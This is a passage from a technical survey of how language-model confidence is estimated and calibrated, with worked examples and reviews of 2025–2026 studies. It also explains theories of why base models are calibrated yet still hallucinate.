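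The question format mattered a great deal. When Kadavath and colleagues replaced the last option with "none of the above", both accuracy and calibration fell, and even the largest model chose that option too rarely. Giving the models twenty solved examples didn't fix this. To choose "none of the above" correctly, a model has to judge each option on its own rather than just compare the options with each other.

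P(True) is obtained by asking the model directly for such a judgement. The 52-billion-parameter model was well calibrated when it judged answers taken from existing tests, apart from some overconfidence at the extremes. Judging its own answers was harder. Without solved examples, P(True) was poorly calibrated and typically near 50%. Examples improved calibration considerably but had less effect on AUROC. Showing the model five of its own sampled answers before asking about one of them also helped, though less for long answers such as computer code. Models of every size were better at judging answers from smaller models, presumably because a model's own mistakes are the ones that seem plausible to it.

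Later work has confirmed the multiple-choice result for base models, but the post-training studies described earlier show that it often doesn't hold for chatbots. Kadavath and colleagues saw an early sign of this in their RLHF models, which looked badly miscalibrated. A single adjustment that flattened the probabilities largely fixed the problem on three tests.

P(True) has had mixed results. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) compared it with answer probability on ARC-Challenge, a set of difficult school science questions. For the small model Phi-2, P(True) had an ECE of 0.06 to 0.08, depending on the prompt, while answer probability had an ECE of 0.13 with or without length correction. P(True) also beat answer probability for an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek reasoning model, but its ECE was at least 0.32 and its Brier score was at least 0.36, worse than the 0.25 that a constant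 score of 0.5 always gets.

### Agreement among sampled answers

Another approach is to ask the model the same question repeatedly and see whether the answer changes. Suppose ten samples contain "Rembrandt" three times, "Rembrandt van Rijn" three times, "It was Rembrandt" once, "Frans Hals" twice and "Johannes Vermeer" once. A second model then groups the answers by meaning, usually by two-way entailment, which puts two answers together if each implies the other. This produces groups of seven, two and one.

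Semantic confidence is the share of samples in the largest group, here 0.7. Semantic entropy measures how spread out the samples are over all the groups, where p_c is the share in group c:

Semantic entropy = −Σ p_c × log p_c = −(0.7 log 0.7 + 0.2 log 0.2 + 0.1 log 0.1) = 0.80

With natural logarithms, the entropy is 0 if all ten samples agree and 2.30 if they all differ. Without grouping, the entropy in this example would be 1.50, because the three ways of naming Rembrandt would count as different answers. If token probabilities are available, researchers can weight each group by the probability of its answers instead of counting samples.

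These scores measure how stable the answer's meaning is when the model generates it again. Nakkiran and colleagues, who also have a theory of when semantic confidence is calibrated, used this kind of score in the math tests described earlier. Hobelsberger, Winner and colleagues (2025) point out its main weakness in *Systematic Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods in Large Language Models*: a model may repeat the same wrong answer every time. Agreement is then perfect, so the score gives no warning of the error.

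### Confidence in an answer, uncertainty about a question

Semantic entropy measures uncertainty about a question, whereas the other scores so far measure confidence in a particular answer. Wang and Zhang (2026), in *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models*, write uncertainty as U(x), which depends only on the question x, and confidence as C(x, y), which also depends on the answer y. For *The Night Watch*, semantic entropy is 0.80 whichever answer the chatbot gives, but confidence should be much lower for "Frans Hals" than for "Rembrandt".

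Some methods can produce both quantities from the same samples. One family, which Kang and colleagues describe, skips the grouping and compares the samples in pairs. Suppose two samples have similarity 1 if they mean the same thing and 0 if they don't, and each sample is also compared with itself. The confidence of an answer is its average similarity to all ten samples, which is 0.7 for Rembrandt, 0.2 for Hals and 0.1 for Vermeer. The uncertainty of the question is 1 minus the average over all pairs:

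1 − (7² + 2² + 1²) / 10² = 0.46

The distinction matters most when a question has several correct answers. Asked ten times to name a 17th-century Dutch painter, a model might answer Rembrandt three times, Vermeer three times, Frans Hals twice and Jan Steen twice. Semantic entropy is 1.37, much higher than before, and semantic confidence is 0.3. But every answer is correct, and P(True) could reasonably be 0.95 for each. A system that withheld answers with high entropy would withhold a correct answer here.

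Turning the entropy into a confidence score doesn't solve the problem. *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* uses a score that equals 1 when entropy is zero and falls smoothly as entropy rises. This scale is convenient, but the questions stay in the same order, so the one about Dutch painters would still rank below the one about *The Night Watch*.

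### Stated confidence

The simplest method is to ask the model for a number. *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (2026) shows the model the question and its full response, then asks for its confidence from 0 (completely unsure) to 100 (absolutely certain). An answer of 95 becomes a score of 0.95.

Wang and Zhang describe prompts that ask the model to reason first, or to give several candidate answers with a confidence for each. Another prompt requires the confidences to add up to 1 and includes a "none of the above" option. The chatbot might then give Rembrandt 0.75, Hals 0.15, Vermeer 0.05 and none of the above 0.05. Considering alternatives can reduce overconfidence. The model can also express its confidence in phrases such as "I am not very sure", but researchers then need a rule or a second model to convert the words into numbers.

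When a model states 95% confidence, it generates that figure as text, just as it generates the answer, and the figure may not match its actual chance of being right. Wang and Zhang warn that stated confidence may reflect a communication style learned in training. Kim and Kang tested stated confidence by giving models answers to rate. The ratings barely separated correct answers from plausible wrong ones, and they favoured the models' own mistakes.

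Small models can be especially bad at stating their confidence. In *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, Cacioli (2026) asked Gemma 3 4B, an open model from Google, 1,000 trivia questions. The model gave near-maximum confidence 98% of the time but was right only 57% of the time. The AUROC of its stated confidence was 0.554, barely better than the 0.5 expected from guessing.

### A classifier trained on activations

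As a model processes each token, every layer computes a long list of numbers, known as activations. To turn these into a confidence score, researchers run the model on many questions with known answers and save the activations from one layer at one position, such as the last token of the answer. They then train a small classifier, or probe, to predict which answers were correct. A common choice is logistic regression:

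Confidence = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · h + b)))

Here h is the list of activations, and training sets the weights w and the constant b. If w · h + b is 0.9 for the Rembrandt answer, the confidence is 0.71. The score measures how closely the activations resemble those for correct answers to the training questions, so it may work less well on other kinds of questions.

On the same trivia questions, Cacioli's probes had AUROCs between 0.619 and 0.837, depending on the layer and token, and the best probe used a middle layer. The entropy of the first token's probabilities had an AUROC of 0.701. Gemma's activations therefore contained much more information about correctness than its stated confidence did.

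Much of a probe's advantage comes from its training labels. In *The Confidence Manifold* (2026), the best probes had AUROCs of 0.757 to 0.890 across three small models. Scores computed from the activations without labels, such as the activations' overall size, never exceeded 0.621. Kadavath and colleagues also trained a classifier to predict, before the model answered a question, whether the model would know the answer. They call this score P(IK).

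The methods differ in what they need as well as in the scores they give:

| Method | Score for "Rembrandt van Rijn" | Access needed | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer probability | 0.30, or 0.67 corrected for length | Token probabilities | Almost none |
| P(True) | 0.80 | Token probabilities, or text with repeated queries | One short query, or several |
| Semantic confidence | 0.70 | Text | Ten samples, plus grouping |
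| Stated confidence | 0.95 | Text | A few tokens |
| Activation classifier | 0.71 | Activations and labelled answers | Training once, then almost none |

When a company doesn't reveal its model's token probabilities, developers can also borrow those of a second model, known as a surrogate.

### Where stated confidence comes from

Three studies published in 2026 looked inside models to find out how they produce the number they write down.

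#### When the model computes it

In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model works out its confidence only when asked, or does so while answering and retrieves the result later. They mainly used Gemma 3 27B and trivia questions. The prompt contained a question, the model's answer, a line break and then a request to rate confidence, ending in a colon. At each token, a language model can use only the text up to that point, so any information about confidence at the line break must have arisen before the model reached the request.

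The first experiment used steering, which means adding a chosen pattern to the model's activations. The pattern used here distinguished high-confidence from low-confidence answers. Adding it at the line break raised the stated confidence, and adding its low-confidence counterpart lowered it. The effect was strongest in layers 21 to 25. Steering at the final colon worked best in later layers, 30 to 35. Steering at the token just after the line break had no effect.

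Kumaran and colleagues next used patching. They hid the answer from the model by replacing the representation of each answer token with an average, and stated confidence fell to the lowest level. They then restored the original activations at a single position. Restoring them at the line break brought back part of the lost confidence, with the largest effect at layer 25. Restoring them at the final colon brought back nearly all of it, but only after layer 30.

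To test whether the line break carried only the answer, the researchers also swapped its activations between questions. Activations from a low-confidence question lowered the stated confidence in a high-confidence one, even though the question and answer stayed the same. Swaps between questions with similar confidence did not have this effect.

Finally, they blocked attention, the mechanism that lets the computation at one token draw on earlier tokens. For this test they used a shorter prompt that asked for a digit from 0 to 9:

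- Blocking the final colon's access to the question and answer changed about 10% of ratings, no more than a control did.
- Blocking its access to the line break changed up to 21%, with the peak in layers 30 to 36.
- Blocking the line break's access to the answer changed about 20%, with the peak in layers 22 to 28.

This suggests that the model forms a confidence signal just after the answer and retrieves it when asked. This probably isn't the only route, since most ratings didn't change under any of the blocks. With the longer prompt, blocking the colon's access to the line break had no effect, which Kumaran and colleagues attribute to information passing through the hundred or more tokens in between. They found similar signals at the line break in two other models, including a reasoning model, and on math and multiple-choice questions.

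Kumaran and colleagues also tested whether stated confidence just repeats the token probabilities. Six measures based on those probabilities together explained only 10% of the variation in stated confidence, while activations at the line break explained 38%. They conclude that the model makes a richer evaluation of how well the answer fits the question. That evaluation isn't necessarily more accurate, since the AUROC of Gemma's stated confidence was 0.71, slightly below the 0.75 of its length-corrected answer probability.

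#### How it relates to accuracy

Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, compared two directions in the activations of models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, one for accuracy and one for confidence. To find the accuracy direction, they asked a model only to solve problems and trained a linear probe to predict how often it got each one right in 50 attempts. To find the confidence direction, they asked it only to rate its chance of solving each problem and trained a second probe to predict the rating.

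In the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, the first probe explained 55% of the variation in accuracy on new questions, and the second explained 85% of the variation in stated confidence. But the two probes' directions were nearly at right angles, as random directions are in a space with thousands of dimensions. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles, stayed below 0.04 in every layer. When Miao and Ungar compared sets of ten directions instead of single directions, the sets were about as far apart as random ones.

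The result depends partly on how one defines a direction. Miao and Ungar also computed a confidence direction by subtracting average activations for low-confidence questions from those for high-confidence ones, and computed an accuracy direction the same way. The similarity between the two reached +0.26 when the model only rated its confidence, and fell to −0.63 when the prompt asked it to both rate and solve. They call this "reasoning contamination", but the name is questionable because the combined prompt asked for the rating before the solution, and the activations came from the end of the prompt, before the model had written any reasoning.

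They then tried to reconnect the two signals by steering the stated confidence on each question toward a target from the accuracy probe. On a set of competition math problems, this reduced ECE from 0.149 to 0.037 for Llama, from 0.351 to 0.033 for Mistral and from 0.360 to 0.107 for Qwen.

#### What inflates it

Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Wired for Overconfidence*, looked for the parts that cause overconfidence in two post-trained models, each with about 3 billion parameters. Each model answered a factual question and then rated its confidence from 0 to 99. For each wrong answer, they made a second version of the conversation, changing only the answer to the correct one. They measured how strongly the model favoured high numbers over low ones in each version, and selected cases where this preference was much stronger with the wrong answer than with the correct one.

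Removing the 3,000 internal connections that contributed most to the difference, under 0.6% of the total, eliminated 74% to 79% of the preference for high numbers. The most important components were in the middle and late layers and largely the same across datasets. Tests with substituted answers indicated that this circuit responds to the answer the model has given, largely regardless of whether it is correct.

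Weakening the ten most important components improved calibration on the full set of questions, including those the models had answered correctly. On PopQA, a set of factual questions about famous and obscure subjects, steering cut ECE from 0.492 to 0.111 for the Qwen model. For the Llama model, ECE fell from 0.570 to 0.018 when the components' output was replaced with an average. A gentler intervention left ECE higher, at 0.063, but gave a better Brier score, 0.146 instead of 0.161. The answers were the same in both cases, so the intervention with the lower ECE had probably made the scores less informative.

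#### Whether the three studies agree

Cacioli reads the three studies as evidence of a "readout failure", in which the model has information about its accuracy but doesn't express it faithfully. The three studies agree that stated confidence has its own internal representation, that researchers can raise or lower stated confidence by intervening on that representation, and that stated confidence isn't a direct report of the model's best evidence about correctness.

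Kumaran and colleagues describe the process behind a model's stated confidence as a sophisticated self-evaluation, whereas Zhao and colleagues describe a circuit that is largely insensitive to whether the answer is correct. Much of this difference may come from what each study examined. Kumaran and colleagues used a much larger model whose stated confidence was moderately informative, while Zhao and colleagues used small models and selected cases where the models were confidently wrong. Both could be right if a model evaluates its answer just after writing it and later components then raise the stated confidence. Nobody has yet tested whether both happen in the same model.

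Miao and Ungar's result is harder to compare with the others because their confidence-only prompt contains no answer. It measures the model's prediction of whether it can solve a problem, so it can't show whether the signal Kumaran and colleagues found after an answer is also separate from accuracy. "Readout failure" is a fair description of the small models but too strong for Gemma 3 27B, whose stated confidence ranked its answers almost as well as token probabilities did.

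### The methods on the same questions

Kang and colleagues compared methods on 1,000 trivia questions from TriviaQA and 1,000 grade-school math problems from GSM8K. The table shows AUROC for one representative method from each approach. MARS is the answer-probability method, and SAPLMA, a small neural network, is the activation classifier.

| Method | Llama-3 8B: trivia | Llama-3 8B: math | GPT-4o-mini: trivia | GPT-4o-mini: math |
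|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer probability (MARS) | 0.763 | 0.730 | 0.792 | 0.735 |
| P(True) | 0.727 | 0.654 | 0.772 | 0.833 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.799 | 0.699 | 0.813 | 0.735 |
| Stated confidence | 0.759 | 0.579 | 0.836 | 0.652 |
| Activation classifier (SAPLMA) | 0.850 | 0.815 | – | – |

The activation classifier did best on Llama, as expected, since it is the only method here that learns from labelled answers. It couldn't run on GPT-4o-mini, whose activations are not public. The ranking of the other four methods varied with the model and the task. Stated confidence was the best of the four on trivia with GPT-4o-mini but the worst on math with both models. On math, P(True) ranked third with Llama and first with GPT-4o-mini.

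These figures don't measure calibration. Hobelsberger and colleagues measured both calibration (ECE) and discrimination (AUROC) on Llama 3.2 3B, a smaller model. On the math problems, its stated confidence averaged 99% while its accuracy was 65%, giving an ECE of 0.335 and an AUROC of 0.548. Answer probability, without length correction, had an ECE of 0.104 and an AUROC of 0.838. On trivia, the average similarity between five samples had a slightly better ECE than answer probability (0.134 against 0.147) but a worse AUROC (0.793 against 0.841).

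The comparison isn't entirely fair. Hobelsberger and colleagues converted answer probabilities to a 0-to-1 scale using the range of values in the test set, so the resulting ECE depends on which questions the set included. The methods also scored different answers to the trivia questions. Of the answers scored by stated confidence, 50% were correct, compared with 61% of those scored by answer probability. The gap in AUROC on math is probably too large to be explained by these differences, but the smaller gaps are less reliable.

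Ou, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested 21 methods on trivia, math and programming in *The Origins of Stochasticity*. Two methods that compare sampled answers in pairs did best overall, though results depended on the task and on whether the model reasoned before answering. Wang and Zhang tested 24 methods that need only text, on newer models including DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5-mini. No method won consistently, but those that combine several signals did well under most conditions. On multiple-choice questions, methods that explicitly used the listed options had the clearest advantage.

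## How uncertainty in the question, the data and the model shapes confidence

Most confidence scores fall when a language model spreads its probability over several answers. It may do so because the question allows several answers, because the training data contained little about the subject, or because the model learned the data badly. Xie and colleagues write that uncertainty in the data or the model influences the confidence estimate. It often does, but the influence depends on how developers trained the model, since a model with no information about a subject can still put nearly all of its probability on one wrong answer.

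### Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty

Statisticians usually divide uncertainty into two kinds. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from chance or ambiguity in the question or the data, and more knowledge would not remove it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from what the model has not learned, and more data or training could reduce it. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2025) treats this division as a convenience that is clear only within a particular model of the situation. Four examples show where the division is clear and where it is not.

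The standard example of aleatoric uncertainty is the toss of a fair coin. The right confidence in "heads" is 0.5, and reading more about coins would not improve on it. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues point out that the uncertainty would be epistemic for someone who knew the coin's exact physical state, because that person could predict the toss better than chance. A language model receives only the text of the question, so its uncertainty about the toss stays aleatoric, but it can still get the probability wrong. *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models* (2026) reports that when a prompt calls for random output from a particular distribution, models' probabilities often fail to match it. Further training on examples from mathematical distributions substantially reduced the mismatch in 12 models, even for kinds of distribution not included in the training. Because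 training could reduce it, the mismatch was epistemic, even though the output was supposed to be random.

Suppose a user asks who won the World Cup in 2023. Spain won the women's football tournament, South Africa the men's rugby and Australia the men's cricket. A model that has learned all three facts may still divide its probability among the three countries. *Uncertainty as Feature Gaps* (Bakman, Kang et al., 2025) classes this variation as aleatoric because it comes from the question and not from a gap in the model's knowledge. But the user could remove it by naming the sport, so it is epistemic if that term covers any uncertainty that can be reduced.

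A rarely recorded birthday is a clearer case of epistemic uncertainty, because there is a definite answer and one more document could supply it. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of Adam Tauman Kalai, the first author, and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the correct date is in autumn.

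A model that repeats a common misconception has also failed to learn something, but its answers may show no spread at all. TruthfulQA, a test built around widespread false beliefs, includes the question of whether you can teach an old dog new tricks. A model that has seen the proverb thousands of times may give a very high probability to "no". Its confidence is then high because the training data repeated the claim so often, even though the claim is false.

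### Splitting total entropy

With several models, one can try to measure the two kinds separately. Suppose researchers train many models that are all plausible given the data, and write θ for the parameters of one of them. They ask each model question x and average the predicted probabilities for the answer y. The entropy of the averaged prediction, H, then splits exactly into two parts:

H[average prediction] = average of H[each model's prediction] + I(y; θ | x)

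The first part, the expected entropy, is the average uncertainty within the individual models. The second part, the mutual information, measures how much the models disagree, or equivalently how much one would learn about the answer by finding out which model to trust. Researchers usually interpret the first as aleatoric uncertainty and the second as epistemic.

The following invented example uses two models and yes-or-no questions, with entropy in natural logarithms:

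| Question | P(yes), model 1 | P(yes), model 2 | Total entropy | Expected entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Will a fair coin land heads? | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 |
| Was this obscure person born before July? Models guess differently | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.69 | 0.20 | 0.49 |
| The same question. Both models are unsure | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 |
| Is this common misconception true? | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 |

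Mutual information detects ignorance only when ignorant models disagree. It works as intended for the coin, and for the birthday when the models make different guesses. But when both models lack the information and assign each answer a probability of one half, it can't distinguish the birthday from the coin, even though a single obituary would settle the birthday question. It also can't distinguish the misconception from a well-established fact.

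Nguyen-Hien and colleagues extend the formula to any extra information C that might reduce the uncertainty:

I(Y; C | x) = H[P(Y | x)] − average over C of H[P(Y | x, C)]

If C is the sport in the World Cup question, and the three countries are equally likely at first, the entropy is 1.10 before the user names the sport and 0 afterward, so clarification can remove all of the uncertainty. Hou et al. (2024) used the same difference in entropy to detect ambiguous questions, but called it aleatoric uncertainty because the ambiguity comes from the data. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues object that aleatoric uncertainty is irreducible by definition, whereas Hou et al. propose to reduce it by asking the user.

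The labels for these sources of uncertainty matter less than what a system can do about each one. If naming the sport would make the answers agree, the system should ask the user which sport they mean. If different models still disagree on the clarified question, the system should look up the answer. Jiang et al. (2021) likewise gave their recalibration method separate features for uncertainty in the model and in the input.

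### Why the split is hard to apply to one language model

A developer normally has one finished language model, and training several equally plausible ones just to measure their disagreement would be extremely expensive. Sampling ten answers from one model can't replace this, because all ten come from the same predicted distribution. Their spread estimates the total entropy but doesn't show how much of it comes from uncertainty in the model. Some alternatives take less compute than training more models, such as averaging over many versions of a small add-on to the model's weights, but these versions share almost everything they have learned and may share the same mistakes.

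Bakman and colleagues note that researchers have no widely accepted framework for measuring the uncertainty of models that generate text, and that most methods are heuristics. They propose a different split, which needs only one model but compares it with an ideal one. Let P be the model's distribution over the next token and P* the distribution of a model that lacks no relevant knowledge or ability. Then:

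−Σ P*(y) log P(y) = H(P*) + KL(P* ‖ P)

The entropy of P* is the aleatoric part. The KL divergence, which measures how far P is from P*, is the epistemic part. For a fair coin, P* assigns a probability of 0.5 to both heads and tails. If the model assigns 0.7 to heads and 0.3 to tails, the aleatoric part is 0.69, the epistemic part is 0.09 and the total is 0.78.

Nobody knows P* for real questions, so Bakman and colleagues approximate it by the same model with the best possible prompt. Finding that prompt is also infeasible, so they derive an upper limit on the epistemic part from the distance between the two versions' activations. They estimate this distance from three features: the model's reliance on a supplied document, its comprehension of the document, and its honesty. On questions about supplied documents, their score improved on earlier methods by up to 13 points on a ranking measure.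 This shows that the score helps to find wrong answers, but without a known P*, nobody can check whether it isolates epistemic uncertainty. The approximation also suits questions about documents better than questions answered from memory, because no prompt can elicit a birthday that the model never learned unless the prompt contains it.

Epistemic uncertainty can come from very different problems. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", and in ten trials it always answered 2 or 3. The correct answer is 1, and the spelling was in the question, but the model processes the word as the tokens D, EEP, SEE and K instead of as separate letters. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, reliably got such questions right by spelling the word out first. More documents would help with the birthday question, but counting letters required a better method.

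### Ignorance alone does not lower confidence

According to Bakman and colleagues, a model that doesn't know the answer to a difficult question tends to spread its probability more evenly, but nothing in the design of a language model guarantees this. The softmax function will give one answer a probability of 0.99 if that answer's raw output is far enough above the rest, whatever the reason. A model asked for an obscure person's birthday could put 90% of its probability on the birthday of a famous person with a similar name.

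Training on text discourages confident guesses about facts the model has no way to infer. For each token, the training loss is −log of the probability the model gave to the actual next token. Suppose the model must predict the birthdays of many obscure people, with no way to infer them and each of 365 dates equally likely. If it gives every date a probability of 1/365, its loss is log 365, or 5.90. If it puts 0.9 on one date and divides the remaining 0.1 among the other 364, its loss is very small when the guess is right, but that happens only once in 365 times, so its average loss is higher, at 8.18.

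Rewarding only correct answers creates no such pressure, because both models would be right once in 365 attempts. The text-prediction loss can teach the model to spread its probability across dates only if the model internally distinguishes people whose birthdays it has learned from those whose birthdays it hasn't. Otherwise, a change that lowers its confidence about obscure people's birthdays will also lower its confidence about Einstein's.

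### How text prediction can produce calibration

Nakkiran and colleagues have developed this idea into a theory of semantic confidence, the share of sampled answers that have the most common meaning. Take again the base model that is 70% confident but right only 60% of the time. There is a simple way to reduce its loss. Whenever its confidence is 0.7, multiply the probability of every phrasing of the leading answer by 0.643, leave all other answers alone, and rescale so that the total is 1:

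(0.7 × 0.643) / (0.7 × 0.643 + 0.3) = 0.45 / 0.75 = 0.6

The part of the loss that depends on this confidence is −0.6 log c − 0.4 log(1 − c), where c is the probability of the leading answer. It falls from 0.696 at c = 0.7 to its minimum of 0.673 at c = 0.6. More generally, when the leading answer's probability is multiplied by e^τ and the probabilities are rescaled to sum to 1, the slope of the loss at τ = 0 is confidence minus accuracy, here 0.1. The slope is zero only if the two are equal, so a model can improve its text prediction by closing any remaining gap between them.

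This adjustment is harder for a language model than for an image classifier, because a language model writes one token at a time and never outputs its semantic confidence. Suppose a model is asked for the capital of Australia and puts 0.7 on Canberra and 0.3 on Sydney. Its first token might be "Canberra", "Sydney" or "The", as in "The capital is Canberra". To change the probabilities of the two answers to 0.6 and 0.4, the model has to reduce the probability of "Canberra" as the first token by 14% and raise that of "Sydney" by a third. If "The" leads to Canberra 70% of the time, its probability should stay the same, and the model has to make the correction later in the sentence. The model therefore needs some internal estimate, at each token, of how likely it is to give each answer, but not of whether that answer is correct.

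The argument has four steps, and Nakkiran and colleagues have proved only some of them:

| Step | Status |
|---|---|
| A model's semantic confidence is perfectly calibrated on a set of questions if and only if no adjustment of this kind would reduce its loss on them | Proved, along with an approximate version for models that are nearly calibrated |
| Pretraining leaves a base model with no easily learned adjustment that would reduce its loss | Conjectured, with partial support from an earlier theorem about neural networks |
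| The adjustment is easy to learn if the model can predict its own answers at each point as it writes | Partly proved: a small circuit added to the model could compute the adjustment, but there is no proof that training would find it |
| A base model is calibrated if it can easily learn to predict its distribution of answers from the question alone | Conjectured from the other steps and tested by experiment |

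The argument depends heavily on the second step. This step is plausible because it requires only that no simple change would improve the model's predictions, not that the model be the best possible predictor of text. But it has to hold for the particular questions in a test, not just for the pretraining data as a whole, so the test questions must resemble the text the model learned from.

The theory also has to explain why Guo and colleagues found severe overconfidence in image classifiers, which developers train with the same kind of loss. Nakkiran and colleagues attribute the difference to when training stops. Developers of language models stop before the loss on held-out text starts to rise, while developers of image classifiers usually care about accuracy and may keep training as the held-out loss gets worse. Training with this loss therefore helps calibration only while the loss on new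 data keeps falling.

The theory predicts calibration for the probability of the leading answer, but not for the whole distribution over possible answers. This calibration can extend to separate groups of questions if the model can tell which group a question belongs to. In an earlier result, Mistral-7B's scores for birth dates were well calibrated overall but very poorly calibrated for Indian and Chinese people, although names often give a strong clue to nationality. The theory wouldn't lead one to expect this result, but the result doesn't refute the theory, because the scores in that study measured agreement in a different way.

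### Tests across models, datasets and answer styles

Nakkiran and colleagues tested the theory on Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama models with 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. They used four datasets of open-ended questions: grade-school math from GSM8K, mainly competition-level math from OpenMathInstruct-2, trivia from TriviaQA, and factual questions from SimpleQA, which were chosen because they were hard for earlier OpenAI models.

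Each prompt included five solved examples, which showed the model whether to answer with a word or phrase, a full sentence, or written-out reasoning (chain-of-thought). The researchers used chain-of-thought only for math. They measured calibration with a smoothed version of ECE, which avoids sharp boundaries between bins.

The theory predicts the result described earlier, that base models are nearly always well calibrated when they answer directly. Their calibration differed little between one-word and full-sentence answers, even though a sentence can be phrased in many more ways. It also didn't depend on the models' size or accuracy. Even models with a billion parameters or fewer were well calibrated, although they got more questions wrong. Kadavath and colleagues had found that calibration on multiple-choice questions improved with size, so the two kinds of calibration may develop differently.

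#### Failures with chain-of-thought

Base models were poorly calibrated on math problems when they reasoned before answering, but calibrated on the same datasets when they answered immediately, so the subject alone can't explain the failure. According to the theory, a model can't predict its final answer to a hard problem from the question alone, since it would otherwise have little need to reason. Pretraining therefore can't easily adjust the probability of that answer.

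The theory doesn't predict the direction of the error. With chain-of-thought, base models were underconfident. Post-trained models were underconfident on the grade-school problems but overconfident on the competition problems.

To test the explanation more directly, Nakkiran and colleagues trained a small add-on to five Qwen2.5 base models to predict the distribution of each model's own answers to grade-school problems from the question alone. For chain-of-thought, the add-on had to predict the final answer without any of the reasoning. They compared its prediction error with the original model's calibration error across 15 combinations of model and answer style. When the add-on predicted the answers well, the original model was well calibrated. The test doesn't use correct answers to train or judge the add-on, so in principle one could predict where a model will be calibrated without knowing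 how often it is right.

The correlation is encouraging but comes from one model family and one dataset. The combinations with large errors were those with chain-of-thought and the smallest model's full-sentence answers. The correlation therefore mostly reflects a difference between chain-of-thought and direct answers, which also differ in other ways.

In loosely related work, *Query-Level Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (Chen, de Melo and colleagues, 2025) asked models whether they could answer a question accurately and measured the probability of "Yes" before they wrote anything. The study used questions with definite answers to focus mainly on epistemic uncertainty. For the 3.8-billion-parameter Phi-3 model, this probability had an AUROC of 0.649 on trivia but only 0.533 on grade-school math, close to guessing. This model's advance estimate seems less reliable for problems that take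 several steps. However, predicting whether an answer will be right is a different task from predicting the answer itself. A score that combined signals from several layers and tokens also generally did better than the probability of "Yes" alone.

#### Failures after instruction tuning

Many post-trained models were miscalibrated with all three answer styles. This is consistent with the theory, because its proof depends on the loss used in text prediction and so does not cover models trained to maximise a reward or match people's preferences. Such models might still be calibrated.

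Results from multiple-choice tests were similar. In the comparison of six models described earlier, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues separated the effect of instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow instructions, from that of the chat format. Instruction tuning alone raised average ECE by 13.1 percentage points, and using the chat format added another 2.7. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense point to one way conversation contributes to this error, which is that a post-trained model is more confident in an answer presented as its own than in the same answer presented as the user's.

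Reward-based training is probably not the only cause of overconfidence. *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning* (2026) found that instruction-tuned models were less calibrated than their base versions in every language tested. Label smoothing on the instruction data, which modifies the text-prediction loss by giving a small share of the target probability to tokens other than the correct one, improved calibration with little loss of accuracy. These results suggest that training on example responses can itself cause overconfidence, even though it uses the type of loss that the theory relies on. One possible reason, based on the contrast with image classifiers, is that instruction datasets are much smaller than pretraining data, and a model may fit them so closely that its loss on other questions rises.

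It is also unclear whether the theory applies to longer answers. *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (2026) argues that earlier work showed semantic calibration only for short answers that depend on a single fact, and left open whether it holds for long scientific answers in which each step depends on the last. The failures with chain-of-thought give some reason to doubt that it does.

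### Why calibrated base models make errors

A well-calibrated model can still make errors, and Kalai and colleagues argue that for base models, good calibration makes some hallucinations (plausible but false statements) unavoidable. Their proof assumes error-free training text, so the hallucinations it predicts don't come from copying falsehoods.

The central idea is that producing valid statements is at least as hard as recognising them. To avoid errors, a model that generates text must in effect rule out every false statement it might make. Kalai and colleagues therefore imagine a test with equal numbers of valid responses, drawn from the distribution of the training text, and errors, drawn evenly from all plausible false responses. They use the base model as a classifier by calling a response valid if its probability is above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. If |V| is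 the number of valid responses, then:

error rate ≥ 2 × (misclassification rate) − |V| / |E| − δ

The last term, δ, measures miscalibration. It considers only the responses that the model gives a probability above 1/|E|, and is the difference between their total probability under the model and their total probability in the distribution of the training text.

Suppose that when an obscure person's birthday comes up, text gives the correct date 80% of the time and "I don't know" the other 20%, but the training sample never included the date. From text about similar people, the model has learned to answer "I don't know" 20% of the time, and it spreads the other 80% evenly over 365 dates. There are two valid responses and 364 possible errors. The model gives each date a probability of 0.0022, below the threshold of 1/364, or 0.0027, so the classifier labels every date an error, including the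 correct one. The correct date makes up 80% of the valid half of the test, so the misclassification rate is 0.4. Only "I don't know" is above the threshold, and its probability is 0.2 under both the model and the text, so δ is 0. The minimum error rate is therefore 2 × 0.4 − 2/364, or 0.79, and the model's actual error rate is just under 0.80.

Kalai and colleagues use nearly the same argument as Nakkiran and colleagues to explain why pretraining should keep δ small. They consider multiplying the probability of every response above the threshold by a factor s, then rescaling all the probabilities to sum to 1. The slope of the training loss with respect to s has magnitude δ at s = 1, so if δ is not zero, some other value of s would reduce the loss. A model flexible enough to make this adjustment should learn it.

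To estimate how often such errors occur, Kalai and colleagues count the facts that appear exactly once in the training data. If 20% of birthday facts do, they expect a base model to hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday facts. They rely on a method that goes back to Alan Turing, which uses the share of observations seen only once to estimate the chance that the next one will be new. Many facts that appear once therefore indicate that many others never appear.

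The formal result applies to facts with no pattern that would help a model guess them. With N training examples, at least 99% of the time:

error rate ≥ share seen once − 2 / (smallest number of possible errors) − (35 + 6 log N) / √N − δ

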